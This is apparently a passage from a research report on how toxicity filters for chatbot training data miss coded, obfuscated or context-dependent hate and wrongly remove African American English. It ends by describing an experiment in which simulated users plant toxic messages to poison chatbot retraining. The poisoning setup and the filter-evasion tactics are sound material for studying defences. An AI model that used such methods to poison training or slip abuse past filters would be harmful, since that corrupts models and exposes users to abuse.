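A dog whistle has an ordinary meaning for most readers and a hateful one for a few. Unlike implied hate, it depends on a particular word or phrase, but that word or phrase is usually innocent in the classifier's training data. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, give the example of "soy", which nearly always means the bean but can also mock liberal men as effeminate. A filter that flagged every use of "soy" would remove a lot of harmless text, such as recipes.

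Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of more than 300 dog whistles. They found that toxicity detectors missed harmful text containing these dog whistles. GPT-3's ability to identify them varied widely with the type of dog whistle and the group it targeted.

Kruk and colleagues tested four later language models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle from that glossary. They gave each model a definition of the term "dog whistle" and asked whether the sentence contained one. They published accuracy and F1, which together determine the number of misses when half the sentences are coded. GPT-4, for example, made 15 errors and had an F1 score of 0.857, which is possible only if it caught 45 of the 50 dog whistles. The same calculation for all four models, without any worked examples in the prompt, gives:

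| Model | Dog whistles missed, of 50 | Other sentences flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini | 12 | 7 |
| Mixtral | 24 | 8 |

The false-negative rates ranged from 2% to 48%, and the two models with the lowest rates produced the most false positives. The researchers also gave the same sentences to 62 crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers saw coded and uncoded sentences equally often, their answers imply that they missed about 39% of the dog whistles. Annotators who label training data may miss dog whistles about as often.

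Some of the models' correct answers were lucky. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present 85% of the time, but it identified the word only 60% of the time and the meaning 55% of the time. The models often picked out some other provocative phrase in the sentence. A filter only has to flag the message, but if the flag depends on the surrounding phrase, the filter may miss the same dog whistle in a milder sentence.

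The test was also easier than a filter's normal work. The models were told to look for dog whistles, a hint that a general toxicity classifier doesn't get, and two researchers had agreed on the label of every sentence. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Giving a model more information can help it interpret coded language. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of how well language models decode extremists' in-group vocabulary, notes that GPT-3 explained dog whistles better when the prompt defined the concept. Kruk and colleagues told models which term to look for and what it secretly meant, then had each model sort about ten sentences containing the term into coded and innocent uses. GPT-4 did best, particularly when the researchers kept only the answers it repeated over three or five runs. A developer can give a guard model the same help only for terms the developer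 already knows.

### Why coded terms outlast no test set

A coded term is useful only while outsiders take it at face value. Once reporters and moderators learn what it means, writers can no longer plausibly deny the meaning, and developers can add the term to their filters. The people who used it then have a reason to switch to another. Kruk and colleagues cite research suggesting that the internet has sped up this turnover.

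A fixed test set can't keep up with these changes. Kruk and colleagues found their examples by searching Reddit and the records of the US Congress for terms in the glossary, so their data could include a new term only after somebody had documented it. They had nine or ten sentences for most of the terms in their sorting test, but only four for one that they added late.

The test also becomes easier over time, because later language models train on articles that explain the old terms. Meanwhile, users move on to terms that nobody has explained yet. If a filter catches 90% of the coded messages that use listed terms and 30% of those that use newer ones, its recall on coded hate falls to 60% once half of the coded messages use newer terms. Its score on the old test is still 90%.

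Researchers can also look for new terms by studying who uses them. *IYKYK* describes an earlier method by de Kock that builds lists of extremist vocabulary from social and temporal patterns in online conversations. The method could find a word before anyone has published its meaning. It would be hard to apply to chatbot logs that the developer has detached from users' accounts, because the social patterns would be gone.

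### Altered spelling and characters

In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) divide the ways of disguising Korean text into five classes. Writers can replace characters with ones that sound similar, replace them with ones that look similar, put words into another script or language, rearrange syllables and spaces, or insert distracting symbols. The researchers derived these classes from real posts on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com.

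They then used rules to disguise pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, applying two to four classes of disguise to each pair. A multilingual classifier they had trained on ordinary Korean sentences had an F1 score of 0.95 on ordinary text and 0.54 on disguised text. After training on disguised sentences instead, it scored 0.90 on disguised text and 0.96 on ordinary text, so the added robustness did not lower its score on ordinary text in this test.

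The recovery shows that a classifier can learn disguises when it has examples of them. The same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new disguise. The fall to 0.54 also doesn't give a false-negative rate, because Lee and colleagues disguised the neutral sentences too, and some of the errors could be false alarms on those.

In an earlier Chinese test, *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced about 30% of the characters in each sentence with characters that sound the same, or swapped words for emojis. Chinese readers could still understand the altered sentences. The sound-alike characters made a list of offensive words almost useless. The researchers also measured each model's macro F1 score, the average of its F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive text. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, fell from 0.80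 to 0.73 with sound-alike characters and to 0.75 with emojis. When they gave it the instructions in English rather than Chinese, the emojis reduced its score from 0.76 to 0.62.

Xiao and colleagues added pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters, expecting it to reveal the original words. The pinyin did not help the three smaller models, and it raised GPT-4o's score on the sound-alike sentences only from 0.73 to 0.74 with Chinese instructions. As with dog whistles, GPT-4o sometimes flagged a sentence after misunderstanding it. In one example it missed the offence because it mistook an insult about overweight women for a remark about a toy.

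Both tests apply fixed rules to every sentence. People who can observe a filter's decisions can instead look for the particular changes it misses.

### Meaning that depends on earlier turns

Some messages are hateful only because of what came before them. "They should all go back" could refer to faulty kettles or to refugees. Sabadin and colleagues give a similar example about grooming. The same message telling a child not to mention a chat to their mother may come from an older sibling planning a surprise or from a stranger.

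Benchmarks provide little evidence of how often filters miss hateful messages that depend on context, partly because their makers remove them. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built a test in four Southeast Asian languages and dropped any statement that annotators considered dependent on context. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves these misses unmeasured. ToxicChat also leaves them unmeasured because it uses only opening messages.

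The closest available evidence concerns references within a single message. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, each message names a group in one clause and attacks it using a pronoun in the next. Scores on this test were noticeably lower than on direct threats, slurs and hateful profanity, which most models recognised in most languages. If a model loses track of a group between two clauses, it may well do so between two turns, though nobody has measured this here.

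A language model can also fail to recognise hostility in a longer discussion, even when it has the whole exchange. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a model judged complete discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In a random check, people found four toxic discussions that the model had missed. Three involved a dispute over tone after someone had closed a request without resolving it.

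Earlier turns can also help a classifier judge an ambiguous message. Yan and colleagues found that, on every chatbot platform they measured, conversations with more toxic user turns also had more toxic replies. A filter that scores each message separately discards this information. But the link may be weaker than it appears, because the same detectors scored both sides, and a reply could score as toxic just for repeating the user's words.

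### Languages with little training data

Developers have far more labelled examples of hate in English than in most other languages, and a filter with good English results may protect other users much less well. Sabadin and colleagues measured the share of implied hate that each system missed in 11 languages, including these six:

| Language | Keyword list | Supervised classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
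|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 42.1% | 15.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 62.9% | 29.3% | 19.3% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 54.3% | 18.6% | 27.9% | 24.3% | 5.7% |
| Polish | 85.0% | 45.7% | 42.1% | 18.6% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 100% | 51.7% | 49.7% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 100% | 18.6% | 72.1% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

The larger Qwen3Guard missed less implied hate than the smaller one in every language except Arabic and Hindi, where it missed more. An average over all the languages would show the improvement but not the decline in those two. With only about 20 templates per language, some differences would arise by chance. Sabadin and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a gap of about 24 percentage points between the best and worst languages for this model. The actual gap was 69 points.

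Arabic and Hindi are both widely spoken, and PolyGuard's training included both. The Hindi result depends partly on the script. The test sentences are in Latin letters, which many people use to write Hindi online, but the keyword list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so it matched nothing. The supervised classifier missed only 19% of the same sentences, so the difficulty doesn't lie in the language itself.

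Ng and colleagues tested 12 language models and also found large differences, though they published F1 scores rather than miss rates. OpenAI's o3 did best in all four Southeast Asian languages, with scores from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian. Pangea, an open model, scored only 0.54 in Tagalog, which its developers had left out of its original training. Its Tagalog score rose to 0.68 after further training on labelled social media posts.

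But the same kind of training reduced the Mandarin score of Google's Gemma from 0.77 to 0.65. Ng and colleagues suggest that the new training posts contained too few of the altered spellings that appear in the Mandarin test. The researchers also left out messages that mix two languages, although they describe mixing as a frequent way to evade filters in the region. A developer with many users in Manila or Jakarta would need a separate test for those messages.

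### From test recall to recall on live chats

Any miss rate depends on the labels, and people disagree about them. *CourtGuard* (2026) audited cases in which its own verdicts differed from ToxicChat's labels and found that many arose from a difference in what was being judged. If a user tries to trick the chatbot into writing something hateful and the chatbot refuses, the request is toxic but the reply is not. A filter that passes this exchange has missed something if the request is being judged, but not if only the reply is. Judging only the reply may be more useful for a developer who trains only on the chatbot's replies.

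Native speakers disagreed so much about Sabadin and colleagues' French sentences that they labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless look-alikes as hateful. Test makers can avoid this by discarding disputed sentences, as Kruk and colleagues and Ng and colleagues did, but the remaining sentences are clearer than many that a filter will receive from users.

Many test sets also contain far more harm than ordinary chats do. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), annotators wrote 1,250 prompts to test a moderation system in commercial use. According to the paper, the resulting rates do not estimate how much harm occurs in live traffic. Recall depends on the mix of toxic messages, so a filter will look worse than it is if disguised hate is more common in the test than in real chats.

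Other features of these tests make filters look better than they are. Public test sentences may have entered the models' training data, their coded terms are ones researchers have already deciphered, and test makers have removed sentences that depend on context. Some errors therefore understate a filter's performance and others overstate it, and finding out which are larger requires labelled messages from the chatbot in question.

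Even real conversations may not be representative of what other chatbots receive. ToxicChat's messages came from the Vicuna demo, one of the two sources of the LMSYS-Chat-1M logs. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes those logs as evaluation sessions, in which people probed and compared models and sent many adversarial and explicit prompts. A homework chatbot would probably receive fewer disguised requests, and perhaps more hateful text that pupils had copied from elsewhere to ask what it means.

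Training experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers plant the toxic messages themselves and know how many there are. On live data, people have to read a sample of what the filter passed, and the result is easy to misread. The GitHub study reports 0.083% as its false-negative rate, but this is the share of passed discussions that were toxic (four of the 4,800 in the sample), which this report calls residual toxicity. At that rate, the full collection of about 123,000 discussions from which the sample came would contain up to about 100 missed toxic ones. With 100 missed, the model's recall would be 90% if it had correctly caught 900 others, but only 50% if it had caught 100.

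## Audits by dialect and identity: the harmless messages that classifiers remove

A filter that misses coded hate can also remove harmless messages because of their dialect. African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, common among African Americans but not limited to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared Perspective API's toxicity scores for phrases in AAE and their equivalents in general American English. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as equally harmless, scored 95%. A training filter using these scores would keep the first sentence and remove the second at almost any threshold.

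### How a dialect comes to look toxic

The problem can start with how messages are collected, before anyone labels them. Toxic messages are rare, so researchers often build labelled sets by searching for messages that contain suspect words. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes a set of tweets collected by searching for terms from Hatebase, a public list of hateful words. Some of those terms are everyday words in African American English (AAE) and appear on Twitter far more often than the others, so the set contained a disproportionate number of AAE tweets.

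Annotators read each tweet without knowing who wrote it or to whom. An annotator who doesn't know the dialect may mistake a friendly word for an insult and mark the tweet as offensive. In the Hatebase set, the correlation between the "offensive" label and a tweet's estimated probability of being in African American English was 0.42. In a second set of 100,000 tweets, the correlation between that probability and the "abusive" label was about 0.35.

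A classifier trained on these labels learns whatever features help predict them. Besides slurs and threats, these features can include spellings and phrases that are common in AAE. Harmless AAE messages then get higher toxicity scores than harmless messages in standard English.

Applying one threshold to everyone does not guarantee equal treatment, because the threshold can turn this difference in scores into a difference in removal. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives an example from toxic-bert, an open-source supervised classifier. A sentence about a Muslim man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.90, and the same sentence about a Christian man scored 0.68. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would remove only the first sentence. At 0.6 it would remove both, and at 0.95 neither.

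### Words that name a group

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced a similar error to their classifier's training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the test comments were toxic, and if the same was true of the training comments, more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. The classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity, which explains why "I am a gay man" scored high in Jigsaw's early tests.

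Dixon and colleagues put a wide range of identity terms into sentence templates to make 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic and half harmless. False-positive rates varied widely between terms, and because every term appeared in the same templates, the differences had to come from the terms themselves.

This test needs no information about the writers, so a developer could run it on a filter even after unlinking all chats from their users. But it only covers messages that mention an identity. Most AAE messages don't, and auditing those requires some way of recognising the dialect.

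### Audits of African American English

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the two sets of tweets and tested it on other tweets from the same set. They used software to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. Among tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, the classifier trained on the Hatebase set flagged 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, whose wording is typical of white Americans. The classifier trained on the larger set wrongly flagged 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive.

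The first classifier labeled 7.9% of toxic white-aligned tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1% of toxic AAE tweets. A training filter built on it would have removed much of the harmless AAE text and kept a larger share of the toxic white-aligned text than of the toxic AAE text.

A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have missed the problem, because the classifier agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of the AAE tweets and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. The annotators must have marked at least 87% of the AAE tweets as offensive, since otherwise a false-positive rate of 46.3% would have produced more errors than the classifier's total error rate of 5.7%. A classifier that calls nearly everything in AAE offensive will usually agree with such labels, whether or not they are right. The true false-positive rate may be higher than 46.3%, because a flag on a harmless tweet counted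 as correct if the annotators had also wrongly marked it as offensive.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the problem was limited to a few data sets. They trained the same simple kind of classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, one of which Davidson had helped to compile. They then applied all five classifiers to random samples of other tweets, written by people who mostly used AAE or mostly used white-aligned English. The table gives the main categories:

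| Who labelled the training tweets | Category | AAE tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowdworkers in the United States | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Crowdworkers in the United States | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| A larger research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
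| Crowdworkers, about half of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Crowdworkers, about half of them in Venezuela | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |

The gap appeared with every group of annotators, including the activists, who took part as experts who might judge more carefully than crowdworkers. The classifier trained on the activists' labels flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned tweets.

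### Whose judgement the labels record

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that annotators' beliefs also affect their ratings. Teaching annotators about AAE may therefore not be enough to solve the problem. The researchers asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without using slurs, five were in AAE, and five contained ordinary swearing. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

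Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and were more likely to rate posts in African American English (AAE) as toxic. Conservative participants showed the same tendencies. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, was closer to an ordinary labelling job because only six people rated each post. It again linked racist beliefs to lower toxicity ratings for anti-Black posts, and conservatism to higher toxicity ratings for posts in AAE.

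The differences were matters of degree. On a five-point scale, Black participants in the first study rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average and white participants rated them 3.59, so both groups generally recognised them as offensive. But developers usually average a few people's ratings to get one label per message, and the average depends on who those people are. *Annotators with Attitudes* also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of participants who strongly endorsed racist beliefs.

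The same annotators can therefore cause a classifier to remove harmless messages in African American English (AAE) and let through abuse aimed at Black people, and changing the threshold can't correct both errors.

### Newer models, reclaimed words and other languages

In a small 2025 audit, independent researcher Ghimire ran toxic-bert, a classifier that developers still use, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, and toxic-bert flagged more of the AAE tweets at every threshold except the extremes. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so most would pass a filter at ordinary thresholds. The higher AAE average comes from a minority of tweets with high scores.

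Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, although some may have been toxic. He also didn't test Detoxify, toxic-bert's recommended successor and one of the two classifiers used on the WildChat logs.

Some words are hateful when outsiders use them but friendly within a group. HateCheck, the suite of short test statements, includes harmless uses of reclaimed slurs such as "queer". According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four classifiers that Röttger and colleagues ran on the suite in 2021 wrongly labelled between about 60% and 82% of these uses as hateful. The same classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs.

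A current guard model has a similar weakness. When Sabadin and colleagues ran the smallest Qwen3Guard on HateCheck, it flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs. It also flagged about 65% of counter-speech, in which someone quotes or mentions hate to oppose it. A chatbot's users could easily write such messages, for example when they paste in an insult they received and ask how to answer it. Filtering out these conversations would remove training examples of how to help.

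Classifiers can also score a community's whole style of talking as toxic. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) scored tweets by prominent American drag queens with a widely used toxicity service. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary of the study, a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, which help members of the community cope with real hostility. Someone who knows the community recognises these as affectionate, but a classifier that scores one message at a time has little context for telling them apart from real insults.

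For other languages, Sabadin and colleagues measured the share of HateCheck's harmless look-alikes that each of their five systems flagged:

| Language | Keyword list | Supervised classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 51.8% | 41.3% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 36.5% | 55.7% | 48.9% | 30.5% | 63.5% |
| Mandarin | 41.5% | 61.8% | 40.0% | 23.0% | 61.2% |
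| Polish | 13.6% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 31.1% | 63.9% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 43.9% | 43.4% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.0% | 57.7% | 22.7% | 19.9% | 56.7% |

These rates are much higher than a filter would produce on ordinary chats, because the test makers chose statements that resemble hate. The comparison between languages is more informative but can mislead. The keyword list flagged no harmless Hindi only because it matched no Hindi at all. The larger Qwen3Guard also flagged harmless text least often in Hindi, the language in which it missed the most implied hate. Judged by false positives alone, both systems would appear to treat Hindi speakers best.

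The amount of harmless text removed also depends on the guard model's settings. The figures for Qwen3Guard count only text that the model labels unsafe. A developer who also removed text that the smallest version labels controversial would lose 78% to 85% of the harmless look-alikes in ten of the 11 languages tested. A cautious developer might still choose that setting for training data.

### Other explanations for the gaps

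Most of the AAE audits rely on software that estimates a tweet's dialect. Its developers matched the locations of American tweets with census data on race, then trained a model to identify which words were typical of which areas. The estimates are a rough guide to a writer's race. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between them and Twitter users' self-reported race. Many African Americans also write in standard English some or all of the time.

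The size of the gap depends on whether tweets are sorted by dialect or by race. When Sap and colleagues sorted tweets by estimated dialect, their first classifier gave tweets in African American English (AAE) an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. When they sorted by users' self-reported race, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. The ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.5, as one would expect if the classifier penalises the dialect and African Americans use it only part of the time. Ghimire kept only tweets whose dialect the software had estimated with more than 80% confidence, so his sample probably contains more strongly marked AAE than its speakers usually write.

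Because the software relies on words, it may identify AAE partly by words that annotators consider offensive. The tweets it selects would then contain more of those words than AAE in general does. Davidson and colleagues could not rule this out, but they did compare tweets that shared a word. One comparison used a reclaimed form of a racial slur, which was 15 times as common in the AAE tweets as in the white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on the American crowdworkers' labels labeled 58% of the AAE tweets with this word as hate speech, compared with 65% of the white-aligned ones, and nearly all the rest as offensive. A filter that removed both categories would have removed almost every tweet containing the word in either group.

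Although the classifier treated the two groups' use of the word almost equally, removing every use would still remove far more harmless speech by African Americans, because the word is usually harmless when they use it among themselves. Overall, the classifier flagged 22.2% of the AAE tweets as offensive or hateful, compared with 8.4% of the white-aligned tweets. The two words that Davidson and colleagues studied, the reclaimed slur and a common sexist insult, were too rare to account for more than a quarter of this difference. Other swear words may account for more of it.

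The AAE tweets may have been more toxic on average. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, and said that testing this would require deep knowledge of each community's norms. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that some topics in one of these data sets were both more common in AAE and more likely to be labeled abusive. Some of the apparent penalty for dialect may therefore be a reaction to subject matter.

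A rough calculation suggests that differences in how often each group posts toxic tweets can't explain the whole gap. Suppose the classifier in the last comparison had 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate for both groups. To produce the observed flag rates, 20% of the AAE tweets and 4% of the white-aligned ones would have to be toxic. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. A rate of 20% among ordinary AAE tweets would be far above that range, so unequal errors more plausibly explain much of the gap.

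Researchers can avoid the problem of base rates by comparing the same message in two dialects, but the rewritten messages may sound unnatural. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that AAE produced by converting standard English with rules or a language model understates the effects of real AAE. The study instead used a language model to translate more than 17,000 real AAE tweets into standard English. Six language models then labeled the sentiment of each version as positive, negative or neutral, and the two versions got different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. This shows that language models still react to dialect, though a different sentiment label doesn't mean a message would be flagged as toxic.

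Audits of identity terms have a similar problem, since few people write sentences like Dixon and colleagues' templates. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) instead provides nearly two million real comments, 450,000 of them labeled for the identities they mention. A developer can use these labels to compare false-positive rates across identities.

Some comparisons show no penalty for AAE. Sap and colleagues' first classifier wrongly assigned the narrower label "hate speech" to 0.8% of AAE tweets and 3.8% of white-aligned ones. But Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on the same labels, and on a different set of tweets it called AAE tweets hate speech more than twice as often as white-aligned ones. A filter that removed only hate speech and ignored general offensiveness might spare more AAE, but a developer would have to check whether that was true of the filter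 in use.

Chance can also create gaps between groups, as it can with miss rates. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that if most groups have an error rate of 10%, an audit needs about 200 messages per group to reliably detect a group whose rate is ten points higher, and about 800 to detect one whose rate is five points higher. The first AAE audits compared two groups and found differences of up to 37 points, which are too large to dismiss as chance.

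### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to give annotators more context. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge 1,351 tweets. They told some workers each tweet's likely dialect and asked others to consider the author's likely race as well. Workers given neither hint said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for those told only the dialect and 30.1% for those also asked to consider race. The share that workers found offensive themselves fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with the race prompt. It fell less with the dialect alone, and that drop could have been due to chance.

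Sap and colleagues caution that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. If so, they could have labeled some abusive tweets as inoffensive. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the labels would improve one.

Dixon and colleagues changed the training data instead. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected identity terms harmlessly, which increased the data by less than 4%. Toxic comments tend to be short, so they also balanced the additions by length. The variation in false-positive rates between terms fell by 29%, and the classifier still ranked ordinary comments by toxicity about as well as before. Adding the same number of random passages made the variation slightly worse, so the choice of passages mattered. The method needs little extra data, but developers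 have to know which words to balance. It would be harder to apply to a dialect, because dialects also differ in grammar and spelling and rarely appear in encyclopedia articles.

A third approach, adversarial training, discourages the classifier from relying on dialect. A second model tries to guess a message's dialect from the classifier's internal representation of it, and the training penalises the classifier when the guess is correct. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that this substantially reduced false positives on AAE with little loss in detecting hate speech. However, adversarial training can't fully correct for wrong labels. If annotators marked a friendly word as offensive in every tweet where it appeared, the classifier may still learn that the word is toxic.

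A developer could also keep the classifier and use a higher threshold for AAE. Whether this would work depends on why the scores are too high. Dixon and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier that gives inflated scores to all comments containing the word "short", toxic and harmless alike. Within that group it still ranks toxic comments above harmless ones 93% of the time, so a separate threshold would fix most of the problem.

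If a classifier can't tell toxic from harmless messages within a group, changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for another. The larger Qwen3Guard ranked implied hate in Arabic above harmless look-alikes only 59% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Sabadin and colleagues found similar results for the supervised classifier in every language. It gave a typical harmless statement a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. It flagged fewer harmless statements in French than in Portuguese but missed more than twice as much implied hate. The researchers warn that making a filter more lenient towards a dialect also reduces its speakers' protection from abuse written in that dialect.

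Separate thresholds have practical drawbacks too. The developer would have to estimate the dialect of every message with software that makes many mistakes. It would also be sorting people by a proxy for race, even though it had removed their personal details. Anyone who learned about the rule could add a few features of AAE to a hateful message to get the more lenient threshold. None of these audits tested separate thresholds, so their benefit remains hypothetical.

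### What the trained model loses

The audits show which messages a filter would remove, but not how removing them from the training data would affect a chatbot. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied a related question in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, where they tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. The method most like a training filter was to train the model further on comments that human annotators had judged non-toxic. The others steered the model's output with a classifier or a second language model.

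They first measured how well each altered model could predict harmless tweets. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of *n* pieces is

exp(−*L*/*n*)

where *L* is the text's log-probability, the quantity that training maximises. Better predictions therefore give a lower perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely continuations.

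All three methods that change the model's predictions raised perplexity on harmless text, and the rise was disproportionate for African American English (AAE) and for tweets that mention minority identities. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 for tweets mentioning minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for AAE as for white-aligned English, and with another steering method at a high setting it was almost 400 times as high.

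Xu and colleagues then gave the models the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned ones, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. Further training on non-toxic comments reduced fluency the least, but all four methods made the models more likely to change the subject, especially after an AAE prompt. In one example, the model trained further on non-toxic comments continued the AAE version of a story about confronting a disrespectful man with text about someone in their sixties wearing a dress.

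Some of the loss may not come from removing toxic comments. Xu and colleagues trained the model on comments from news sites and tested it on tweets, and they attribute some of the higher perplexity to this difference. They compared the further-trained model with the original GPT-2 rather than with a copy trained on the same comments unfiltered. Training on a collection with little AAE could make a model worse at AAE even without a filter.

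Later work suggests that the dialect is still scarce in training data and models still handle it poorly. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite research by Deas and colleagues showing that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American language from the web text used to train language models. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. They also cite Mire and colleagues' finding that reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, often prefer standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that all six models it tested preferred to continue AAE text in standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for instance, five of them preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Grammatical features such as the double negative had the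 strongest effect. These findings are consistent with a loss from filtering, but none of these studies compares copies of a current model trained with and without a toxicity filter.

Dialect doesn't always make a chatbot more cautious. Haq and Saldías gave two open models more than 2,000 prompts on race, religion, gender and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black. When the instruction was in AAE instead, they almost never refused, although their replies tended to be more negative about the people or groups in the prompt. The models' safety training therefore seems to make them respond more to words that name an identity than to dialect. The AAE instruction was a single sentence written by the researchers, so the models might respond differently to AAE as people really write it.

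The audits used tweets, Wikipedia comments and specially written statements, and none has been repeated on conversations that developers collect from chatbot users. The gap could be smaller in those conversations, because people use reclaimed slurs and mock insults mainly with friends, and some may switch to standard English when they write to a chatbot. It could also be larger if users often paste in abuse they want help with, or if the developer deletes a whole conversation, or everything a user has written, because of one flagged message.

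The loss of African American English (AAE) from training data could grow with each round of retraining. Xu and colleagues expect that AAE speakers who get poor answers will switch to standard English or stop using the system. The next batch of conversations would then contain less AAE even before filtering, leaving the next version of the chatbot less to learn from. To test this, researchers would have to follow a chatbot through several rounds of retraining and measure both how much AAE its users write and how well it replies.

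## Training experiments: what a chatbot learns from filtered conversations

Researchers can test how toxic messages missed by a filter affect a chatbot by planting toxic messages in a batch of conversations, filtering the batch, training a chatbot on the rest and counting its toxic replies. Weeks and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind for dialog-based learning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 study, apparently by Weeks and colleagues, as the first to examine deliberate attempts to make deployed chatbots toxic.

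### Two chatbots and their simulated users

Weeks and colleagues retrained two small chatbots. They made the first, DD-BART, by training a 140-million-parameter language model on about 13,000 everyday dialogues from websites for English learners. The second was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, a predecessor of BlenderBot 3. Meta had trained it on dialogues selected to show empathy, knowledge and personality.

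Paying people to abuse a chatbot would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so other chatbots played the users. The researchers generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations for each chatbot. In 1% to 40% of these, a share the researchers chose, a malicious program wrote something toxic on each of its turns. It controlled only the user's side of the conversation and had no access to the training. The researchers then retrained each chatbot on 60,000 user messages, with the three turns before each message as context. They repeated this with five random selections of messages and averaged the results.

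The toxic messages came from three sources. One was a list of 1,351 abusive tweets, which the program used regardless of what the chatbot had just said. The others were a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments and a general language model prompted to be rude, which both wrote messages to fit the conversation.

The main measure is the response toxicity rate, the percentage of test prompts to which the trained chatbot gives a toxic reply. Weeks and colleagues measured it separately on 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 toxic ones. They judged the replies with a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and tuned to avoid false alarms. In a test on comments, 95.8% of those it flagged were toxic, but it missed about a third of the toxic ones. The true rates are therefore probably higher than the reported ones.

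### How toxicity rises with the share of toxic conversations

The chatbot trained on Reddit comments was usually the most effective source of toxic messages. With its messages and no filter, the response toxicity rates were:

| Conversations with a toxic user | DD-BART, toxic prompts | DD-BART, clean prompts | BlenderBot, toxic prompts | BlenderBot, clean prompts |
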